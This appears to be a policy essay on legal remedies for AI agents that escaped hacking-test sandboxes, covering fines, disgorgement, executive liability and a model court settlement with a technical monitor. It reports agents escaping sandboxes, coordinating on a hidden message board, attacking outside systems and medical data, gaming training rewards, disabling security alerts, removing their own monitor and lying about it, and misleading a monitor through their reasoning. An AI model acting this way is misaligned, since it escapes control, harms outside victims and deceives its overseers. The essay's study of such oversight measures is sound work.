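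People v. Johnson & Johnson shows how the number of violations can grow when a company misleads the public. California sued over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, and in 2020 a judge found that the company had concealed serious risks from doctors and patients. He estimated how many times the misleading material had reached people in California, counted about 275,000 violations of two consumer-protection laws, and imposed $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. In 2022 an appeals court accepted most of the count but reduced the penalty to $302 million, because the state had not shown what sales representatives said in many conversations.

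California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. If the state proved that a misleading statement had reached a million people in California, and a judge counted each person as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. That is more than 50 times the largest figure in the table. The state might therefore collect far more for OpenAI's published statements about its tests than for the tests themselves. Such a penalty would give developers a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but they could also respond by disclosing less about them.

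The judge would still decide how much to impose for each violation. The judge must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, as well as the company's assets, debts and net worth. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Proof of this would support a higher penalty. The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines. To decide whether a penalty is excessive, California courts consider the company's fault, the harm done, the penalties in similar laws and the company's ability to pay.

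OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. The $50 billion figure comes from anonymous sources and is an annualised rate, roughly a recent period's revenue extended over a year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the rate. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the same $50 billion rate, well below earlier reports. The difference barely matters for a penalty of $2,500 per violation, but an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion on the $50 billion figure and $2.1 billion on the earlier, higher one.

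### Giving up the profits

California also wants OpenAI to give up what it gained from the alleged violations, a remedy called disgorgement. Since 2024, the state's attorney general has been able to seek disgorgement in these cases even if the money never belonged to a victim. It could cost OpenAI much more than a penalty based on 80 incidents, but the court would first have to identify the gain.

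OpenAI has no overall profit to give up, since it posted an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But a company that loses money overall can still gain from a particular violation. To measure that gain, the court would need to compare OpenAI's position with what it would have been if OpenAI had tested safely.

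The simplest basis for a penalty is the money OpenAI saved by not building a better sandbox or hiring more people to watch the tests. Prosecutors based Boeing's 2021 criminal penalty on a similar saving. Engineers can estimate this saving fairly well, but it may be small.

Saved time is worth more and is harder to value. Suppose that skipping a safety check let a developer release a model a week early, and that the model earned $10 billion a year. One week's revenue would be about $190 million. If only a fifth of that was new revenue, because most customers would have paid for the older model anyway, the gain falls to about $38 million before subtracting the cost of running the model. The developer would dispute each of these assumptions, and the break-in might have come from a test that had no effect on the release date.

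The Supreme Court held in Liu v. SEC (2020) that disgorgement in federal securities cases cannot exceed the wrongdoer's net profits, so courts must deduct legitimate expenses. The ruling does not bind California courts interpreting California law, but OpenAI could cite its reasoning. An AI developer spends so much on chips and staff that whether any profit remains could depend on how the developer divides those costs among projects.

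Disgorgement alone would not deter a company that expects to escape punishment most of the time. If the chance of punishment is 20%, a developer that gained $20 million would give back only $4 million on average. To make the violation unprofitable, an authority would have to add a penalty of more than $80 million to the disgorgement.

### Do fines work in practice?

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States. They used the mills' monthly reports of discharges into rivers to test whether a mill was less likely to exceed its permit after authorities in its state had recently fined it or another mill. One additional fine reduced the rate of violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the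 fined mill, apparently because they learned that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary measures had no detectable effect.

The result suggests that a penalty against one AI developer could influence all of them. But the mills had permits with numerical limits and had to report their discharges every month, so the regulator was likely to learn of a violation. AI developers have no comparable limits and file no monthly reports. The fines in the study were also not assigned at random, so other changes in a state around the time of a fine might explain part of the improvement.

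Foreign bribery is harder to detect. In *Foreign Bribery*, a working paper on cases US authorities brought under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin compared companies' estimated gains from contracts won with bribes to the full cost of getting caught, including fines, investigations and the fall in the share price. For companies that faced only bribery charges, the costs roughly equalled the gains. Companies that had also committed accounting fraud lost much more, largely because investors and business partners stopped trusting them.

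But most companies that paid bribes were never caught. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the chance that a company paid bribes from the chance that authorities discovered the bribery, which they estimated at about 6%. On that estimate, a company deciding whether to pay a bribe could expect to profit from it. Either the penalties or the chance of detection would have had to be about nine times as high to remove the expected profit. These figures are uncertain because nobody can observe undetected bribes, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

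AI break-ins resemble bribery more than they resemble the mills' discharges, because most of the evidence is in the company's own files. Raising the chance of detection, *p*, may also be more practical than raising the penalty, *F*. A court would hesitate to multiply a $2 billion penalty by nine, but a law requiring developers to keep and search complete logs could raise *p* considerably.

Damage to a company's reputation might add to the penalty, though perhaps only a little. In 2005 Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied companies accused of breaking environmental laws and found that their market value fell by about the amount of their legal penalties. There was little sign that customers had punished them as well, probably because pollution mainly harms people who do no business with the polluter. Most victims of an escaped agent do no business with the company responsible either.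 But corporate customers may react more strongly if they worry that an agent they use could break into their own systems.

### Can executives be responsible for what they did not know?

If a fine on the company does not reach the people who took the risk, the law can punish them directly. The US precedents come from food and drug law. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), a company had bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped some that were mislabelled or too weak. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It did not require proof that he knew anything was wrong with the drugs, only that he had a responsible share in the business that shipped them.

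United States v. Park (1975) applied the rule to a much larger organisation. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They wrote to Park about Baltimore, and he asked his staff to deal with the problem, but a second inspection in 1972 found more signs of rats. A jury convicted Park and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but had not done so.

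Later sentences have been harsher. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa company whose eggs caused a nationwide salmonella outbreak. Both had pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

A rule like Park's would address what went wrong at OpenAI in early July more directly than a fine. Not understanding the warnings from May protects the people who restarted the tests from liability under the CFAA, but under Park's rule it might not protect a senior officer who had the authority to make sure such warnings arrived and never did so. An officer facing that risk would have a personal reason to ask other teams what they had seen before approving a test.

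Courts could not apply the rule to OpenAI's executives today, because the food and drug law creates a minor offence that requires no guilty intent, whereas the CFAA requires intentional access. Congress would have to write a new offence, and Senators Hawley and Murphy have presented their bill partly as doing that. Murphy's press release, Targeted News Service's *Murphy, Hawley Announce Breakthrough Bipartisan Legislation* (2026), warns developers in its headline to prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time". 葉 reports that Murphy thinks executives could go to jail if their companies' products cause damage.

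It is less clear which executives he means. The bill makes operators and developers liable, but most developers are companies, which cannot go to prison. If the bill relies on ordinary criminal law to reach individuals, prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive personally took part in the offence or helped commit it. A chief executive who never saw the test plan would then be fairly safe from conviction. To hold that person liable, the bill would need a clause like Park's that covers anyone with authority to prevent the violation.

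Civil suits can name executives without a new criminal law. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, which does not concern break-ins, names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five OpenAI entities as defendants and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's suit names no executive, but it lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets the state add people or companies later. Executives may not bear personal fines themselves, because companies often buy insurance for them or reimburse them. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, allows this in many cases if the executive acted in good faith, though a settlement can forbid reimbursement.

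### Taking back pay

A clawback is a rule that lets a company recover pay it has already given to an employee. Since late 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to recover some bonuses from senior executives if the company corrects serious errors in its accounts, whoever was at fault. A break-in by an agent would not trigger the rule unless it led to false accounts. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, but OpenAI is still private, so the rule does not apply to it.

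A company can write a broader clawback into its own contracts. Wells Fargo used one after employees trying to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In April 2017 its board took back a further $75 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. The sum was large enough for other bankers to notice, but the board acted only after the scandal became public. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for improper sales practices.

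Prosecutors can encourage companies to act sooner. Under a pilot programme that began in March 2023, the Justice Department's Criminal Division reduced a company's fine by whatever pay the company recovered or withheld from employees involved in the misconduct. Albemarle, an American chemicals company, withheld about $763,000 in bonuses from employees in a foreign-bribery case and received an equal reduction. That was less than 0.4% of its total settlement of more than $218 million.

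AI developers pay many of their senior staff largely in shares, which makes it easier to hold some pay back. A settlement could require the person who approves high-risk tests to wait three years for part of their shares, and to lose that part if they approve a test without the required checks. This would suit cases where the harm is discovered late, as it was with Anthropic's January break-in.

### Scapegoats and silence

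Britain offers some evidence that personal responsibility changes decisions. Since 2016, its banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a violation in their area. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, evaluated the system in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on behaviour. However, the firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator, and a survey cannot show that violations fell.

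Personal liability may also fall on the wrong person. Prosecutors charged only the backup driver after the Uber crash in Arizona, and the only person to stand trial over Boeing's deception of the FAA was a technical pilot. An AI developer could easily blame the engineer who set up a sandbox, even if executives had set a release date that left no time to check it. A company might also make a safety officer responsible for tests that the officer has no power to stop. Park's rule offers some protection against this because it gives powerless officers a defence. Naming the responsible executive in advance, as British banks do, would also help.

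Concealment is the harder problem, because a company may benefit from reporting a break-in while the manager who approved the test could go to prison for it. Prosecutors reward companies that report, but that manager decides whether to open an investigation and what to tell the board, so the company may never get the chance. The threat of prison could also discourage engineers from writing down their doubts about a test.

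A penalty for hiding a break-in avoids much of this conflict. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet, while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the company. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation. He was convicted for hiding the breach rather than for failing to prevent it, so a security officer who reports a breach promptly has little to fear from this kind of penalty.

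A new law for AI developers could take the same approach. An executive who hid a break-in, or knowingly approved a test without a required check, could face prosecution and lose deferred pay. An executive who completed the required checks and promptly reported an escape would face neither, even if the company had to pay for the damage. The law would still need a lesser penalty, perhaps a fine like Park's, for executives who deliberately avoid hearing about problems.

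## Which remedies would change how agents are built and tested?

A penalty for hiding a break-in gives executives a reason to report it, but by then the agent has got in. The companies' reports and METR's investigation show fairly clearly which earlier decisions a remedy would have had to change.

### The decisions behind the break-ins

OpenAI had to remove the hacking filters from its hacking tests to measure the models' full ability, but it also ran the tests without a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. OpenAI already used that system on many training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, and measuring hacking ability did not obviously require leaving it off. When the company later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that its customers' agents receive, attempts to compromise outside infrastructure were up to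 100 times rarer.

OpenAI next had to decide how far to trust its sandbox. It had tested the sandbox, but agents inside could still use a shared internal service connected to the internet, and they found previously unknown flaws in it. The service also let the agents contact one another. METR concluded that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

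Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet from the start, so its models did not need to escape. Their instructions described the environment as closed and did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic has since acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's settings. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where the internet connection was deliberate, a Claude model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search. The two sets of tests differed in many ways, but the gap suggests that an average over many tests is a poor guide to the risk of a particular one.

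OpenAI also had a chance to stop its tests after a security tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using the internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded the service. The company restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

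The June alert makes it harder to blame the failure on one team's silence in May, because staff noticed the message board a second time before the restart. Better communication would have helped, but so would a rule against restarting a test after an unexplained escape.

Training probably made the agents more willing to cheat. OpenAI's software had rewarded some agents for cheating during training. In one case, an agent got hold of a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it into its answer and received a high score. The July test, called ExploitGym, contains 898 exercises, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. METR reports that the test's creators think 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way.

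Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 tasks with known ways to cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much a few flawed tasks among thousands of sound ones contribute to it, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for what its own models did.

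The last decisions were how quickly to respond and when to tell the victim. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the company's first alert. In that time, the agents took control of a group of OpenAI's own research machines. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day, but took weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

### What the companies changed without a court order

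By 25 July OpenAI had shut down the model that led the attack. It paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts) on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company is putting two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk agents, and it now requires the reasoning monitor whenever it trains or tests its more powerful models with tools. After a very serious alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

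Anthropic paused its hacking tests and resumed them under new conditions. Staff or outside testers should now verify that the test environment is isolated before every test, confirm that each exercise has a solution, and tell the model what it may attack. The company built software that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow similar rules.

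These changes began before any of the lawsuits over the break-ins. OpenAI shut down the model a month before Alabama's subpoena, and Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own search. Publicity, customers' worries and the prospect of new laws probably all contributed, though their effects are hard to separate. The companies also had their own security to protect, because an agent that can escape from a sandbox can attack its developer, as OpenAI's did in July.

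Self-interest gives companies less reason to tell victims. OpenAI's August plan gives staff 30 minutes to investigate a serious alert, but it sets no deadline for notifying anyone outside the company. When OpenAI published the plan on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. The Australian government did not hear of it for another two weeks. A court order would therefore probably add more to notification and outside checks than to basic sandbox design.

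Later incidents suggest that the companies' changes were useful but incomplete. On 3 October an OpenAI agent doing internal coding work switched off security alerts, and three days later another removed its own monitor and denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. The August plan had called for monitoring agents like these, but the software still allowed them to run unmonitored. OpenAI published the incidents within about two weeks, much sooner than it had reported the Medicare breach.

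Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data, sometimes on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said it had notified each agency involved. But the cases happened outside the hacking tests, where it had concentrated its August changes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

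No break-in with a known date began after the companies made their August changes. That is encouraging, but a few months without a known case do not prove much. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case, so later ones may not have been found yet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both companies have paused or slowed some work but are still building such agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

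### Matching remedies to decisions

The table rates the main remedies against the decisions above. R means the remedy can cover the decision, C means an outsider could check whether the company complied, and T means the remedy could take effect in time for the next model. A dash means the remedy doesn't cover the decision. The ratings are judgements based on the precedents, and they assume that whoever writes the order or agreement includes terms about testing.

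| Decision | Injunction | Limits on models or computing power | Monitor or technical committee | DPA | Mandatory audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards to remove | R, C, T | R, T | R, C | R, C | R, C | R |
| How to isolate the test | R, C, T | – | R, C | R, C | R, C | R |
| When to stop or restart it | R, C, T | – | R, C | R, C | – | R |
| What to reward in training | R | R, T | R | R | R | – |
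| When to tell victims | R, C, T | – | R, C | R, C | R, C | R |

Injunctions would do the most to change how agents are built and tested, but only if a judge grants one before trial, because a final judgment would come far too late. On 26 August OpenAI was still describing its Astra model as upcoming. By 6 October an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was removing its own monitor, and California did not sue until 16 November. By then, an order that named only the models involved in the July attack would already have been out of date.

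Limits on models or computing power can take effect within days, as happened to Anthropic in June, but they mostly stop work without improving it. A ban on tests with the filters removed would not have shown OpenAI how to run the next such test safely, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the company was obeying the ban.

Audits usually come too late to affect the decision to restart a test. OpenAI opened its incident on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Penalties can influence most of the decisions if managers expect them, but a court may take years to impose one. Penalties have little influence over training rewards, where a mistake may go unnoticed. The table leaves out damages, which only compensate for past harm.

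No remedy deals well with training. A judge could order a developer not to reward cheating, but Anthropic was already trying not to. In the spring it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems, and it later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A judge could also order a company to review its training tasks, but an outsider could not easily tell whether the company had reviewed them well.

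Even a rule that every exercise must have a solution is difficult to apply, because an exercise that no model has solved may be impossible or may just be hard. Developers need hard exercises to notice when a new model becomes more dangerous. It seems better to let agents report without penalty that they are stuck, and to require a person's approval before they keep trying past a time limit. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them to reason for longer.

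Newer models may also behave better without becoming safe. In Anthropic's simulated version of its most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so roughly 30% of the time. Since nobody knows how to reduce that rate to zero, courts cannot order a company to do it, but they can require developers to run tests on the assumption that the agent will try to escape the test environment.

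### A model settlement

Suppose a large developer's agents escape from a hacking test and break into a software company's servers. A state attorney general sues under a consumer-protection law, the parties settle before trial, and a judge turns the settlement into a three-year court order. The order avoids the need to prove intent under the CFAA, a problem that would weaken a DPA, and it gives the judge the final say over any dispute.

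The order applies to any run in which staff have removed a model's hacking filters or asked it to attack a computer. It covers future models, foreign offices and contractors. Its main terms are these:

1. Before each test, an engineer from outside the testing team tries to get out of the sandbox and signs a record of the result. At least two independent barriers must separate the agents from the internet.
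2. The company keeps full records of all its agents' actions and network connections for three years, where neither the agents nor the testing team can alter them.
3. Within 72 hours of first suspecting that any agent has entered an outsider's computer, the company tells the computer's owner, the attorney general and the monitor.
4. The judge appoints a technical monitor, whom the company pays. The monitor sees every unexplained alert and can pause a test for up to five days, or longer if the judge agrees.
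5. The monitor stages at least four harmless escapes a year without warning, and a second team searches a random sample of old records.
6. A skipped check costs $30 million the first time, $60 million the second and $120 million the third. A second breach also brings a one-month ban on these tests, and hiding a break-in brings a six-month ban. An escape that the company reports on time is not a breach.

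In Romero-Barcelo, the Supreme Court let the Navy keep training while it dealt with its violation, which supports the isolation term. The company could try to evade the term by calling a hacking test something else, so the order defines a test by what staff do. A harder problem is that an engineer could spend an hour on the check and miss a flaw. OpenAI's sandbox had passed its tests too, so the order requires a second barrier in case the first has an unknown flaw.

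The closest precedents for a term on records are the Microsoft and Google orders, which let committees demand the companies' documents. The term must also cover contractors, because PG&E had to ask its contractors for records it should have kept itself. A company could also keep its analysis from the monitor by having its lawyers hire the experts. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, worked for its lawyers, and American law often protects such work from disclosure. The settlement should therefore give the monitor the raw records and a factual account of each incident, whoever prepared it. The monitor should compare the records with the cloud provider's, because agents can falsify the record of their actions.

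The deadline for notice is based on EU data-protection law, which generally gives companies 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to a regulator. Facebook's 2019 order also required reports of some breaches. OpenAI would have met this deadline in July, counting from its first alert, but missed it by almost four weeks in the Medicare case. Because a company could delay by insisting that it was still investigating, the clock starts when it first suspects a break-in, and the first notice can be short. The company must also get the notice to someone who can act on it, which OpenAI at first failed to do when it emailed Australia.

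The monitor's power to pause a test has the weakest support. Monitors and technical committees have mostly advised, and an appeals court cancelled Lessig's appointment partly because his role went further. But unlike Microsoft, which objected to Lessig, this company would agree to the monitor, and the judge could overrule any pause. The waiting period in the Google order is a milder version of the same idea. A hostile company could flood the monitor with trivial alerts or challenge every pause in court, so the monitor should be able to set rules for which alerts matter, and a pause should stay in force during a challenge.

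Gujarat's re-checks support the surprise checks, and Carnival's advance visits to its ships show how a company might defeat them. If staff would miss one escape in five, four staged escapes have about a 59% chance of revealing at least one miss (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>). This assumes staff don't know when to expect the staged escapes, so the monitor should choose the dates and tell only one or two people at the company.

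ZTE's suspended ban is the model for the last term. The payments can deter a company that would save $20 million by skipping a check, as in the earlier example. If the monitor catches 80% of skipped checks, a $30 million payment has an expected cost of $24 million, which is more than the company saves. But a company that expects to gain $1 billion by releasing a model early would still pay, so the bans matter more than the payments. Fixing the amounts in advance also avoids an argument about what counts as one violation.

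If this order had been in force at OpenAI last summer, the monitor would have received the alert on 27 June and could have paused the tests before the outage. Even if the isolation checks had then missed the new way out, the monitor would have known before the restart that agents had escaped once. The order would not have prevented the Medicare breach, but Australia would have heard about it much sooner.

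### Objections

Security researchers could reasonably worry that the order would hinder defensive work, especially since some tests need a live internet connection. Anthropic resumed its tests within weeks under similar conditions, which suggests that a large developer can work under them. A small outside tester may not be able to, and the order would cover it as a contractor. The developer could lend such testers a sandbox that the monitor has already checked. For tests that need the internet, the settlement could copy Anthropic's approach of deciding case by case whether it can detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

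The settlement might also make companies disclose less. Boone notes that California's complaint cites one of OpenAI's own incident reports. A company that reads the complaint may decide to publish fewer such reports. Excusing promptly reported escapes would protect a company only from penalties under the settlement, because a victim could still sue. The parties could agree, as in the Google order, that the monitor's reports can be used as evidence only to enforce the settlement. That would make some lawsuits harder, but victims would still receive their own notice and could use the information in it.

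According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Requiring every developer to keep such a log would be more durable than relying on goodwill, and the most open company would no longer be the easiest to sue. A single settlement cannot achieve this because it binds only the company that signs it.

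The same limit applies to the fear that work will move to less careful rivals. The order would bind the company that signed it even abroad, but competitors could keep testing as they liked. The company should not lose many customers over an extra check that takes a few hours, and OpenAI has already voluntarily accepted much longer delays. The greater difficulty is that OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match its July models soon, and a settlement with one developer would not bind the people who run them.

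Finally, agents may be too fast for supervisors. Google's technical committee was slow to start, and in July OpenAI's agents took over research machines within hours of the first alert. A monitor who had to approve every stop would usually be too late. The settlement could instead bar these tests until the monitor has started work, then require software to end a run automatically when it detects a possible escape. A person would be needed only to restart the run.

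Automatic stops can fail as well. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews runs after they finish, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The software should therefore also watch network traffic, which can reveal a connection to an outside computer even if the model's reasoning describes that computer as simulated. The October incidents at OpenAI are a reason to run the software on machines the agents cannot reach.
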